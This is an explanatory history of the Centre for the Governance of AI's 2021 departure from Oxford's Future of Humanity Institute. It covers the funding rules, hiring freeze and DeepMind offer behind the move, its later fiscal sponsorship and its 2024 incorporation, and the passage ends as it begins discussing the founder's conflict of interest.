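# The Centre for the Governance of AI's 2021 move from Oxford University to an independent nonprofit

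## GovAI and its place inside Oxford before 2021

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a think tank that studies how governments, companies and other institutions can manage the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence. It now has offices in Washington and London, where it publishes research and trains people for careers in the field. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, started GovAI as a research group at Yale University and then brought it to the University of Oxford, where it became part of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded FHI in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including the risk of extinction. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent nonprofit.

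### From Yale to Oxford

Dafoe's Global Politics of AI Research Group began at Yale in 2016. The Governance of AI Program followed at FHI in 2017 and became a centre in 2018. These dates come from GovAI's 2021 announcement of its departure, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*. GovAI treated 2018 as its founding year in that announcement, but now uses 2016.

Dafoe moved from Yale to Oxford in stages, and funders supported his research at both universities. In July 2017, Open Philanthropy gave Yale two gifts worth $299,320 for his research, according to Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI*. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is an American grantmaker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, and is GovAI's largest known funder. The gifts paid for two full-time research assistants, travel and conferences. Open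 Philanthropy said they also covered Dafoe's salary, relocation and health insurance for the work he would do in Oxford over the next year. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, gave another $276,000; its *Governance of AI Programme* still lists Dafoe as a Yale researcher. After he moved, Open Philanthropy gave Oxford £323,646 for the same line of research.

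According to FHI's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), the institute wanted him because its researchers had come to think that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough. They saw getting people to develop and deploy safe systems as a separate set of problems. Anders Sandberg worked at FHI from its early years, and he warns that his history is neither unbiased nor complete. There is little reason to doubt him on dates and staffing, but his account of FHI's quarrels with the university comes from one side.

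GovAI grew but stayed small. In its annual report for 2018, it counted five full-time researchers and presented its new title of "Center" as a signal of growth. By the 2020 report, it had nine researchers and a network of 21 affiliates and collaborators. According to Sandberg, it eventually became the largest team in FHI, which had about 40 staff at its peak. Despite the new title, GovAI was still a team within FHI, an institute at Oxford University, and was not a legal entity of its own.

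Three of Dafoe's colleagues matter for what came later. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher, had worked with Dafoe on how the balance between attack and defence shifts as both sides invest more in a conflict. He also criticised his own field, arguing in a long 2020 interview that the classic arguments about catastrophic AI accidents often rest on loosely defined concepts and toy thought experiments. He became GovAI's director after the move. Markus Anderljung arrived in 2018 as one of two project managers, and by the time the 2018 report came out he was using the title Head of Operations and Policy Engagement. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI and the author of *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk for general readers, worked outside the GovAI team, but the 2021 announcement listed him among the people likely to play a prominent part in the new organisation.

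### What AI governance research is

Dafoe was affiliated with both Yale and FHI when he described the AI governance problem, in *Governing the AI Revolution*, as working out which worldwide rules and institutions would make it most likely that people develop and use advanced AI in beneficial ways. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* defines AI governance more broadly, to include local as well as global rules, and institutions other than governments. By this definition, a statute and an AI company's internal policy on what research to publish both count as AI governance.

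While technical AI safety researchers try to build systems that behave as intended, governance researchers ask what would lead a company or a state to use safety methods when a rival is moving faster, or who should receive the profits if one company gets far ahead.

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) sets out a research agenda for the field, which Dafoe first drafted in July 2017. It consists largely of questions he thought could prove pivotal, with pointers to the existing literature on each.

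Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) compared the Chinese government's AI strategy with its earlier science and technology plans, and connected the policies to what AI development depends on, such as hardware, data and trained scientists. Ding then built an index to measure any country's AI potential and used it to benchmark China's capabilities. Sandberg credits the report with correcting several common misconceptions about competition between the United States and China.

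In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues published a policy proposal called the windfall clause. An AI developer would promise in advance to give away a substantial part of its profits for the common good if it ever captured an extremely large part of the world economy through transformative AI. The proposal depends on developers signing early, because a company gives up little by signing while it thinks such profits are unlikely but would give up a great deal once it had them.

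Ding's project needed a China specialist, and work on the windfall clause needed people who understood companies and contracts. Neither mainly required philosophy, the discipline of FHI's parent department.

### Who had to approve a grant, a contract or a hire

GovAI answered to FHI, FHI to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, and the Faculty to the university. The Faculty's submission to REF 2021, the national assessment of research at British universities, lists FHI as one of several research centres, each under a professor of the Faculty. When Oxford advertised on PhilJobs for a director of its new institute for ethics in AI, which was also part of the Faculty, the post reported to the Chair of the Philosophy Faculty Board. Bostrom probably had a similar reporting line. The Humanities Division sits between the Faculty and the university's governing Council. The University of Oxford's *Humanities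 Divisional Board Members* currently lists two members from the Faculty on the division's board.

This hierarchy mattered mostly because of money. The University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 1 of 2010* (2010) set the financial rules for every level. Oxford has amended them many times, as late as 2023, so some of the exact sums may have been different in GovAI's years. The rules cover funds from any source and treat all money receivable by the university as the university's income. If Dafoe persuaded a donor to support his research, the money belonged to Oxford, and he could spend it only in the ways Oxford allowed.

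The route for a grant depended on whether the university classed the money as a gift or as research funding. Nobody may accept payment of a gift of more than £20,000, or agree to its conditions, before consulting the university's Development Office. Gifts of £20,000 or more also go through a review of whether Oxford should take the donor's money. Research grants go through the central Research Services office. According to a later University of Oxford job description, its staff check each application for costs, risk, space and legal compliance, authorise it before it goes to the funder, and then accept the award on the university's behalf.

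Acceptance does not yet mean that a researcher can spend anything. The steps in the University of Oxford's *Overview of Awarded Grant Management*, a guide for the paediatrics department, run roughly as follows:

- The researcher forwards the funder's letter to the department's grants office.
- Research Services reviews the contract and signs it.
- The grants office checks the costing against the award and submits it to Research Services, which reviews it and creates a project code.
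- A separate office, Research Accounts, loads the budget onto the code and tells the grants office that the project is live.
- The grants office tells the researcher.

The Faculty's own procedure may have differed in detail, but FHI certainly found it slow. Sandberg describes a small grant that took 308 emails to reach FHI's account within the Faculty, counting only those sent after both the funder and the university had approved it. An FHI administrator jokingly defined one "Oxford" as the work of reading and writing 308 emails. The grant story is a single anecdote, presumably remembered because it was extreme, but it places the delay inside the Faculty, since the university had already approved the grant.

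Only a handful of officers can sign a research contract for Oxford: the Vice-Chancellor, the Registrar, the Chief Financial Officer, the Executive Director of Research Services, and anyone to whom they delegate the power. GovAI's director could therefore negotiate a research agreement with an AI company, but somebody in central administration had to sign it unless he held such a delegation. Ordinary spending was easier to approve. The head of a unit can commit up to £100,000, the divisional board up to £1 million, and the university's planning and resources committee up to £5 million. Council decides on anything larger. According to the University of Oxford's *Contract management guidelines*, a person who manages a budget may still have no authority to sign a contract.

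The Faculty's influence was greatest in hiring. In FHI's early years, Sandberg recalls, academics from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, and candidates needed work that those academics would recognise as scholarship. He adds that FHI found it nearly impossible to arrange senior posts for people whose discipline belonged to another faculty, and that the rules shut out candidates without a conventional academic career. These restrictions were more awkward for GovAI, which needed political scientists, lawyers and economists, than for a team of philosophers. Paperwork was also stricter for jobs. The head of a unit can let staff sign ordinary contracts, but Oxford has a separate rule for employment contracts.

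GovAI depended on Oxford even for its contact address. At the end of 2020, it asked anyone who wanted to work with the group to write to Anderljung at a Faculty of Philosophy email address.

Most of these controls exist for sensible reasons. Oxford is liable for the contracts its staff sign, and under the rules on gifts its Development Office must watch for criminal money and for donors who want the university to give work to particular people. A small charity has to make similar checks, but it can usually do so with fewer people between the request and the decision.

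### Open Philanthropy's grants to FHI

Before 2017 FHI had an income of about £1 million a year, mainly from academic grants, which came irregularly. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended £1,620,452 in general support, which the recipient may spend on any of its work. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) reports that FHI planned to put £1 million of it into unrestricted reserves, raising them from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, and to spend the rest on new junior staff. With a year's income in reserve, FHI could offer someone a job without waiting to hear about a grant application, or keep a researcher on between grants.

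General support removes the funder's restrictions but not the host university's. FHI's reserves still belonged to Oxford, and its job offers still had to go through the Faculty, even when they no longer had to wait for a funder.

The next award, which Open Philanthropy recommended in July 2018, was much larger, at up to £13,428,434 over three years. The maximum averages more than four times FHI's 2017 income each year. The Future of Humanity Institute announced it as a contribution of up to £13.3 million, the largest donation in the Faculty's history. Only £6 million was committed at the outset, and the rest depended on hiring. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* gives the total committed by its last update, in January 2021, as $12,250,810, or between £9 million and £10 million at most exchange rates of the period. One of the largest portions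 was for attracting and keeping staff in biosecurity research and in the Governance of AI Program.

The hiring condition made sense for the funder, since a donor does not want millions of pounds sitting idle in a university account. But because the Faculty controlled appointments, the condition also gave it considerable power over how much of the award FHI could collect. From 2020 the Faculty limited FHI's hiring and fundraising ("the freeze"), and a large part of the money was never spent.

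Like a university, an existing charity can take in money, employ staff and sign contracts for a group that has no legal entity of its own. Under this arrangement, called fiscal sponsorship, the group comes under the authority of the charity's trustees. GovAI used fiscal sponsorship for a time after leaving Oxford, before becoming a 501(c)(3), the US tax status for charities, which makes gifts deductible and limits lobbying.

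In 2021, GovAI left its university host and became a nonprofit. It told supporters that its mission would stay the same and that its core research would largely do so too. People who run or fund university centres should be able to judge when a similar move is worth making by comparing how GovAI fared afterwards with what it had at Oxford and with what became of FHI.

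## Why GovAI decided to leave

GovAI and its former colleagues at FHI explain the departure differently. In its 2021 announcement, GovAI said it was leaving because DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had offered Dafoe a senior role that Oxford would not let him hold alongside his university post. The announcement does not mention the freeze. Three years later, Sandberg wrote that GovAI had left to escape bureaucratic restrictions imposed by the Faculty's administration. He gives this reason twice and does not mention DeepMind either time.

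If the job offer was decisive, GovAI's move is mostly a precedent for centres that depend on one person's appointment, but if the main reason was the Faculty's restrictions, it applies to any unit whose host can stop it from hiring.

### The refused dual appointment

According to the announcement, Oxford told GovAI that Dafoe could not hold a university post and an outside job at the same time, and that GovAI could not remain an Oxford-affiliated research centre unless he held both. He could therefore take the outside job only if GovAI gave up its place in the university. The announcement does not say who at Oxford made the decision, or why.

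Oxford's rules did not require it to refuse. Under the University of Oxford's *Council Regulations 5 of 2004* (2004), a head of department or faculty board chair can approve up to thirty days of outside work a year with no loss of pay. Longer commitments go to the divisional board, and if it agrees, the university deducts salary. For the most time-consuming jobs, the regulations suggest a partial or full secondment. *Holding outside appointments*, Oxford's staff guidance, recommends deducting 1/260 of a full-time salary for each day beyond the thirty. A half-time job at DeepMind, at roughly 130 working days a year, would have cost Dafoe 100 days' pay, or about 38% of his Oxford salary. Oxford has updated both documents since 2021, so the details may have differed when he asked.

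Under the same guidance, staff have no right to an outside appointment. A head of department may refuse one for operational reasons, because of a conflict of interest, or because it would cause tension with the sponsor of a research grant. Any of these reasons could have applied to Dafoe, who ran a growing team on philanthropic money and studied how to govern companies like the one that wanted to hire him. It is unclear which of them, if any, Oxford had in mind.

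Oxford had allowed other people to work for both the university and DeepMind. When DeepMind hired the founders of two start-ups in 2014, Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, reported that three of them were professors who would hold joint appointments with the university. But those professors worked on machine learning and computer vision, and a faculty of philosophy might see less benefit in sharing a political scientist with DeepMind.

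Garfinkel is perhaps a better comparison. The announcement named him and four FHI colleagues as likely to be prominent in the new organisation, subject to the university's approval. When the nonprofit launched, GovAI described him as its acting director and as a research fellow and head of the AI Governance Team at FHI. So Oxford apparently let an FHI researcher run an outside charity, though it had refused to let GovAI's director work for an AI company.

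GovAI gave some further reasons as background. It had already considered setting up a nonprofit, mainly because administration would cost much less and it could take on new activities. It also said that most of its members worked outside Oxford, at other universities, companies and think tanks. Its 2020 annual report is consistent with this, crediting affiliates at OpenAI, DeepMind, GitHub and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), an American think tank, among other places. Having members elsewhere made leaving Oxford easier, but it was hardly a reason to leave, since those affiliates did not need GovAI to move.

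### The freeze and the paperwork

The main evidence for Sandberg's explanation is the freeze, which he dates to 2020 and attributes to the Faculty. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, journalist Tom Ough's history of FHI for the magazine Asterisk, dates it to late 2020 and attributes it to the university. The freeze covered research scholars (young researchers on a two-year programme) as well as staff. Oxford later relaxed the hiring limits from time to time, by negotiation. Every former FHI member Ough interviewed believed that Oxford meant these measures to throttle the institute.

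FHI's staff probably did not mistake a general cost-saving measure for an attack on them. The whole university stopped most recruitment in April 2020 because of the pandemic, initially for twelve months, as BBC News reported in *Coronavirus* (2020). But the University of Oxford's *Recruitment freeze and Redeployment Protocol* (2020) exempted research posts up to grade 10 if external grants paid for them in full, and most of FHI's money came from outside. A university worried about its finances would also have little reason to stop a unit from raising funds.

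The pandemic rules may still have made things worse, though no source connects the two freezes. The rules' main text exempts externally funded administrators, but the summary requires approval from the division or a central panel. If Oxford treated Open Philanthropy's money as a gift instead of a grant, it may not have counted as external funding.

A hiring freeze was especially dangerous for FHI because it had to recruit constantly to stay the same size. According to Sandberg, it hired people on contracts of two or three years, since the university made it practically impossible to dismiss anyone, and offered extensions to perhaps 30% of them. If FHI had kept to this practice through three years without hiring, it would have lost about 70% of its staff, though in reality it would presumably have tried to extend more contracts. GovAI's researchers probably had similar terms, and GovAI wanted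 to grow.

Sandberg attributes the unspent part of the £13.3 million award to the Faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring and to the freezes it later imposed. He does not say how much was left. An anonymous commenter on a forum thread about Sandberg's report put FHI's bank balance in 2020 at £10 million or more. That seems too high, because Open Philanthropy had committed only about that much by January 2021 and FHI had been spending from it. The commenter argued more convincingly that a ban on fundraising could not have been fatal to FHI, which had millions in hand but lacked permission to employ people.

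Carrick Flynn confirmed in the same discussion that the 308 emails were his and that the number was not an exaggeration. He was part of the governance team when it started at FHI in 2017, and he co-wrote the windfall clause paper. He had moved to CSET by the time of GovAI's 2020 report, so the episode probably happened before the freeze. If so, the slow paperwork predated the freeze, and lifting the freeze would not have fixed it.

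In 2020, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a project that forecast the spread of Covid-19 in the first wave. He wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. Ough reports that accepting the grant proved too difficult for the university, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened.

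Neither Sandberg nor Ough offers an equivalent example from GovAI, such as a researcher it could not appoint or a grant it had to turn down. This is the largest gap in the evidence for Sandberg's explanation. In the 2020 report, Dafoe wrote that GovAI was excited about growing its team, and he expected to open applications for its fellowship in spring 2021. He also called Oxford a rich intellectual environment. He may have expected exceptions to the freeze, or he may have thought an annual report was the wrong place to complain.

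### Oxford's side of the quarrel

The university has said almost nothing in public about any of this, and its statements concern its decision to close FHI in 2024. It told the Oxford Times that it regularly considers the best structures for academic research and had decided on closure after doing so. It told Cherwell that the decision was difficult. When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it repeated the statement about structures. Several FHI staff told him that relations had worsened under a new Faculty chair who arrived in 2018, but the chair declined to comment.

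Bostrom told Ough that the university justified closing FHI by saying it lacked the operational capacity to manage it. The same problem could explain the freeze. By Ough's account, FHI had become larger than the Faculty that housed it, and each new researcher brought work for the Faculty's administrators. Sandberg's explanation of the unspent money also begins with limited capacity. The Faculty may have stopped FHI from hiring because it could not handle the extra work, rather than out of hostility, though the two would have looked much the same from inside FHI.

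The Faculty and FHI also judged research differently. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty valued much-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. GovAI produced two major reports and 15 academic publications in 2020, but these mostly appeared in places such as *Security Studies*, *International Organization* and the proceedings of an AI ethics conference, so they probably did little for a philosophy faculty's standing among philosophers.

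FHI was also difficult for the university to host. Its staff used Gmail instead of the required Outlook and travelled without filling in risk assessments. They once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, so the Faculty kept paying the monthly charge. These problems were minor, but FHI did more damage by asking Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy. According to staff, the lobbying was poorly received, which is understandable because a small institute's largest donor was now bypassing the administrators responsible for it.

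Some of the harshest criticism of FHI comes from its own side. Sandberg admits that the institute neglected university politics and made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how people would take its messages. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator who dealt with the Faculty for four years, was harsher. In the discussion of Sandberg's report, he wrote that the breakdown was not one-sided, but predicted that Bostrom's incompetence in managing the relationship would turn out to be the biggest single cause of the outcome. He thought the problems could have been fixed early on. He seems to have worked at FHI mostly before GovAI arrived, so his account is more useful for understanding how the quarrel began than for understanding the freeze.

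Ough notes in a footnote that the Global Priorities Institute, another young institute working on very large questions, had survived the same Faculty's bureaucracy when he wrote. He describes it as less zany than FHI and easier for academics to recognise as scholarship. This suggests that the Faculty could tolerate an unusual institute, and that FHI's conduct, or its kind of work, contributed to its difficulties there.

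Almost all this testimony comes from people who worked at FHI, and Asterisk discloses that it receives money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's main funder. Nobody from the Faculty has given a named account. I therefore trust the FHI witnesses most when they criticise their own institute and least when they explain the Faculty's motives. I think they are fairly reliable on what the Faculty stopped them from doing.

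The question of blame was secondary for GovAI, because the quarrel was mainly between Bostrom's institute and the Faculty, and a team leader within FHI had little power to settle it. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the Research Scholars Programme, resigned with a letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but said he had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back administratively by about a year. Such unpredictable setbacks made it hard for teams within FHI to plan their hiring.

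### A trigger and a standing cause

The two explanations overlap. In its announcement, GovAI included administrative overhead among the background reasons for leaving. In its report on 2021, it described greater flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and programme development as a particularly significant result of the move. The freeze had restricted hiring and fundraising.

GovAI had good reasons to keep quiet about the freeze. Five of the people it wanted needed the university's permission to take part, and it was going to share a building with FHI. In its report on 2021, GovAI thanked Oxford and FHI for an "excellent initial home". Sandberg had no such need for tact when he used the word "escape" in 2024. But he was writing an epitaph for FHI, which the university had just closed, and he was interpreting the motives of GovAI's leaders as a colleague rather than as one of them.

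The DeepMind offer best explains the timing. Nothing in GovAI's 2020 report suggests that it was about to leave, and FHI, which faced the same freeze but whose director had no such offer, stayed. Bostrom now wishes he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020. He now considers the restrictions reason enough to have left, but he did not act on them then, perhaps partly because his staff valued their link with Oxford. FHI's case shows that a grievance can last for years without leading to a spin-out (when a unit leaves to continue as a separate organisation).

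The offer does not explain why GovAI left instead of finding another director. The restrictions probably did matter here, because they made every way of staying less attractive. GovAI's earlier interest in a nonprofit also suggests this, but only weakly, because GovAI described the nonprofit as a way to support the wider community of people working on AI governance for the sake of the long-term future, and it could have existed alongside an Oxford centre.

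Most likely, the DeepMind offer forced GovAI to make a decision, and conditions under the Faculty made it more inclined to leave. GovAI would probably have stayed at least through 2021 without the offer, and it might well have looked for a successor to Dafoe if there had been no freeze. The documents don't directly support either counterfactual.

### The alternatives in 2021

GovAI's decision to leave is documented, but the arguments for and against each alternative have to be inferred from the circumstances.

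If Dafoe had turned DeepMind down, GovAI would have kept its director, title and place at Oxford, but it would have remained under the freeze. Its standing would also still have depended on one person's employment, so another attractive offer would have raised the same problem. No source indicates whether he considered refusing.

A university would ordinarily have appointed a new director, and Garfinkel was available. FHI did keep an AI governance team under him, so the group could have continued in some form without Dafoe. It might have lost its status as a centre, since Garfinkel was a research fellow and each of the Faculty's research centres came under a professor. Recruiting a senior political scientist from outside would have been difficult because of the freeze and because senior appointments from other disciplines were nearly impossible. Any recruit's salary would also have had to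 fit Oxford's pay structure.

GovAI might have moved to another department. In the 2020 report, Dafoe mentioned increasingly productive connections with the Department of Politics and International Relations, the Department of Computer Science and the new institute for ethics in AI. Politics was the obvious choice because Dafoe was a political scientist, whereas joining the ethics institute would have kept GovAI in the Faculty of Philosophy. There is no record that GovAI approached any of them. FHI later discussed a transfer to the Faculty of Physics, but it never happened, and FHI staff suspected that the philosophers had sabotaged it. Even after a transfer, GovAI would still have been subject to the university's central rules on grants, contracts and pay.

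Oxford has since given Dafoe a position in another part of the university. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Allan Dafoe* lists him as a visiting fellow while he works as a director at Google DeepMind. But a visiting fellow does not run a centre, so the fellowship is weak evidence of what another part of the university would have offered him in 2021.

Leaving removed the Faculty, the division and the central offices from GovAI's decisions all at once. But GovAI also had to find a new employer and a new way to receive money, and it gave up the right to call itself an Oxford centre. It reduced the risk by leaving gradually. The group stayed in the same building, and Garfinkel kept his FHI post, so he at least would still have an Oxford job if the nonprofit failed.

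The Faculty's restrictions on FHI continued, with occasional exceptions, until Oxford closed FHI in 2024. If the Faculty had reconciled with FHI and lifted the freeze within a year or so, the decision to leave would have looked hasty. It would also have proved a mistake fairly soon if Oxford had refused permission to Garfinkel and the others, or if researchers had preferred their university contracts to jobs at an untested charity.

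## Setting up a legal home outside the university

For its first three years outside Oxford, GovAI was a project of an existing charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. GovAI got its own legal entity in 2024.

Sources disagree about when GovAI became independent. GovAI says on its website that it left the university in 2021 to become an independent 501(c)(3), and EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* (2022) gives the date as June 2021. But UKTN's *Effective Altruism charity sees funding plummet after imprisonment of major donor* (2025) lists GovAI among the projects its former sponsor still ran. Company and charity filings establish the later dates.

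| Date | Event | GovAI's legal position |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | GovAI announces that it will leave | Part of Oxford University |
| 28 October 2021 | GovAI relaunches as a nonprofit | Project of the sponsoring charity |
| November 2022 | The sponsor's donor FTX goes bankrupt | Unchanged |
| November 2023 | The sponsor decides to release all its projects | Unchanged |
| 7 August 2024 | GovAI incorporates a UK company | Still a sponsored project |
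| 15 November 2024 | GovAI leaves the sponsor | US nonprofit with a UK subsidiary |

### From announcement to relaunch

The date given on the EA Forum is probably the date of the announcement. At that point, GovAI had a placeholder website and a mailing list, but it was still forming a board, raising money and setting up the new organisation.

According to GovAI's report on 2021, most of the work was done by Anderljung, Alexis Carlier and Anne le Roux, its heads of policy, strategy and operations. Over several months, they completed the departure from Oxford, arranged the sponsorship, redrew the organisation chart, built a new website and brand, and raised money for the coming years. If the announcement came in June, they had less than five months before the relaunch. They had few employment contracts to arrange, because Anderljung expected most of GovAI's collaborators to stay employed elsewhere.

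GovAI had first said that Dafoe would co-lead the new organisation, but at the relaunch it presented Garfinkel as acting director and Dafoe as president, with an advisory role. Several researchers led their own areas, such as the economics of AI. Dafoe, Ord, Ajeya Cotra, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner sat on an advisory board. GovAI immediately advertised for a chief of staff to take over a range of duties. Garfinkel was handling most of them at the time, so the new organisation depended heavily on him.

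GovAI was also only partly independent. It now operated under its sponsor's legal status instead of Oxford's. Garfinkel still held his FHI post, and GovAI stayed in FHI's building, where the sponsor also had its offices.

GovAI has not explained why it chose a sponsor instead of setting up its own charity straight away, but the most likely reason is speed. A new charity has to register, open a bank account and set up a payroll before it can pay anyone, whereas a sponsor has already done all of this. When GovAI later set up its own entities, it took about a year from when the sponsor decided to release the projects it hosted, even though GovAI already had money and employees. If it had tried this in 2021, it would probably have relaunched in 2022 and might have lost people while they waited. The disadvantage of a sponsor was that GovAI would have to move again, and in 2021 it was already calling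 the arrangement temporary.

### What the sponsor did, charged and controlled

The charity later changed its name to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), and the Centre for Effective Altruism became the name of one of its projects, so GovAI kept the same legal sponsor throughout.

Under fiscal sponsorship, a funder makes its grant for a project to the sponsor, which records the money in a fund restricted to that project. The sponsor also runs payroll and pensions, pays bills and files audited accounts, while the project's director runs the work. According to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024), GovAI's fund, one of 24 restricted funds, received about £2.5 million that year and paid out about £2.4 million.

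GovAI returned £166,235 to the Long-Term Future Fund, which had given it money restricted to two years of an employee's costs. The fund was part of EA Funds, another project of the same charity, so the grant and the refund both moved between accounts of a single legal entity. The restriction still applied, and GovAI could not simply keep what it had not spent.

GovAI has not published what it paid for sponsorship. Its *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024) lists $3.9 million in spending for 2023, including $1.1 million (28%) on overheads, some of which presumably covered the sponsor's services. The sponsor's central costs were £6.2 million in the year to June 2024, about 26% of its non-grant spending. In the following year, the charity charged projects for central services according to use, as reported in Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the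 Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025). It recorded the charges as reductions in each project's income, so GovAI's share cannot be separated out.

The sponsor's trustees were legally responsible for GovAI's money and staff, while GovAI's advisory board could only advise. The trustees delegated daily decisions to their chief executive and the project directors, but did not adopt a formal scheme for this until early 2023, more than a year after GovAI arrived. Two trustees had other ties to GovAI. McCauley was one of its advisers, and Claire Zabel worked for Open Philanthropy, its largest funder. Both left the sponsor's board in March 2024.

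GovAI still had fewer layers of approval above it than it had at Oxford. In its report on 2021, GovAI called the sponsor's operational support "enormously helpful". The sponsor held GovAI's money at the time, but GovAI's greater freedom to hire suggests the praise was sincere.

### The sponsor's crisis

The arrangement also exposed GovAI to trouble unrelated to its work. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of the sponsor's biggest donors. The sponsor's income rose from £18.7 million in the year to June 2021 to £140.6 million the following year, according to OpenCharities' *Effective Ventures Foundation*. FTX's charitable foundation filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison.

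In December 2022, the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a statutory inquiry into the sponsor. The commission reported in May 2024 that the trustees had acted diligently and complied with their legal duties. By then the sponsor had agreed to repay £3.34 million to the FTX bankruptcy estate, which released it from all further claims.

GovAI seems to have lost no money to the crisis. The sponsor charged the whole settlement to a separate fund. GovAI's fund fell from £2.15 million in July 2022 to £1.23 million a year later because GovAI spent more than it received, but the fund still held between five and seven months' spending at the end of both crisis years. GovAI's reports for 2023 and 2024 mention no missed salaries or cancelled programmes. Still, the outcome depended on a settlement and an inquiry that GovAI did not control. If either had gone badly,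 GovAI would probably first have seen payments frozen or funders refusing to send new grants through the sponsor.

In November 2023, the trustees decided to turn every project into an independent organisation and take on no new projects. They expected this to take one to two years, after which the charity would wind down. UKTN attributes the decision to the loss of FTX's donations, but the trustees said that separation would best serve the charity's purposes and maintained that the charity had enough money for all its activities. A shortage of funds therefore seems a weak explanation. The trustees may have concluded that so many unrelated projects should not share one set of legal risks, though they did not say so.

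Unlike its departure from Oxford, GovAI's second exit followed from its host's decision. GovAI had no option to stay, and the host set the rough timetable. GovAI told its supporters in 2024 that independence would help it build a global presence and closer relationships with partners, which may well be true.

### GovAI's own legal entities

GovAI now consists of an American 501(c)(3) parent and a British nonprofit that it controls. The British entity is a company limited by guarantee, so instead of shareholders it has members who guarantee its debts up to a small sum. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) explains that the parent's control ensures both entities serve only charitable, scientific and educational purposes. An American parent also suited GovAI because its largest funder was American and it planned to open a Washington office.

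Companies House's *Company Overview for Centre for the Governance of AI (15883729)* dates the British company's incorporation to 7 August 2024, a little over three months before GovAI left the sponsor. GovAI was still planning to establish the American entity in its report covering early 2024 and described it as new in its next report, so the entity probably gained 501(c)(3) status during 2024. Charity Navigator's *Centre for the Governance of AI Inc* lists the charity as unrated for lack of public data, which also fits a recent founding better than one in 2021. GovAI's current website presents its departure from Oxford and the creation of its own legal entities as one event, though they were three years apart.

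The advisory board became a board of directors with legal responsibility for the organisation. Dafoe and Cotra left it, and the remaining members invited two academics to join: Ding, who had written GovAI's report on China's AI strategy, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former FHI administrator. The British subsidiary got a separate board of three, two of them GovAI employees.

GovAI also had to replace the services it had been buying. It more than doubled its operations team in 2024, partly to take over the sponsor's functions. That year it spent roughly $790,000, or 13% of its $6.07 million total, on contract services, including lawyers, though only part of that can have gone toward the exit. For comparison, Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism spinout costs EVF UK* (2024) records a $460,000 grant for a larger sister project's departure from the same sponsor, and a second grant to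 the sponsor's American affiliate.

GovAI reported no disruption to its programmes. Nobody outside the organisation has confirmed this, but it hosted 36 fellows in 2024, up from 24 in 2023, which would have been difficult during a serious administrative failure.

### Where such a move can fail

Staff contracts were a risk in 2021 because Garfinkel and four colleagues needed Oxford's permission to take part. At the relaunch, all five were on the team or the advisory board, or about to join, so they had presumably either obtained permission or given up their university posts. GovAI has not published the terms. In the year when GovAI and four other projects later left their sponsor, the sponsor made no redundancy or termination payments, so the projects' employees apparently moved without being dismissed.

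Visas can delay a move even when all the staff want to come. A British work visa usually ties a foreign researcher to an employer licensed to sponsor visas, and a new organisation must get that licence before it can sponsor anyone. GovAI included visa fees in its staff costs for 2024, but it has not described how it handled existing visas in either exit.

In May 2021, GovAI researchers and their collaborators published a survey of 524 machine-learning researchers. Somebody also has to remain responsible for any personal data in the responses. GovAI has not documented what happened to research data when it left Oxford. Its *Privacy Policy* (2026) covers both of its present entities, but it dates from long after the move.

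It is equally unclear who owns GovAI's past work. GovAI kept its name and continued to list reports from its Oxford years as its own. After the announcement, Anderljung still linked to copies of many of them on FHI's website. A group in this position needs permission to republish its work, or at least copies of its files, in case the former host takes the site down. GovAI has not published any agreement with Oxford about copyright or the name.

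Grants held by the university were probably the hardest thing to transfer, because the money belonged to Oxford under its rules. There is no public record that any of Open Philanthropy's award to FHI moved with GovAI, which raised new money for its relaunch.

The second exit is better documented. GovAI's fund at the sponsor held £1.13 million in June 2024 and nothing a year later. The fund paid out £1.40 million in that time, but at the previous year's rate GovAI would have spent only about £920,000 before it left in November. A growing team may explain part of the difference. The sponsor presumably also transferred the remaining money to GovAI, as it seems to have done for Giving What We Can, another departing project. However, the sponsor's list of grant recipients does not include GovAI by name.

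## Handling the founder's DeepMind job and other conflicts of interest

Outside Oxford, Dafoe could take the DeepMind job and keep a leading role at GovAI, a combination the university had refused. This created a conflict of interest, because GovAI studies how states might regulate AI companies, and one of those companies would now be paying GovAI's founder. Oxford's refusal, whatever its reasons, would have prevented the conflict, but now GovAI had to manage it.

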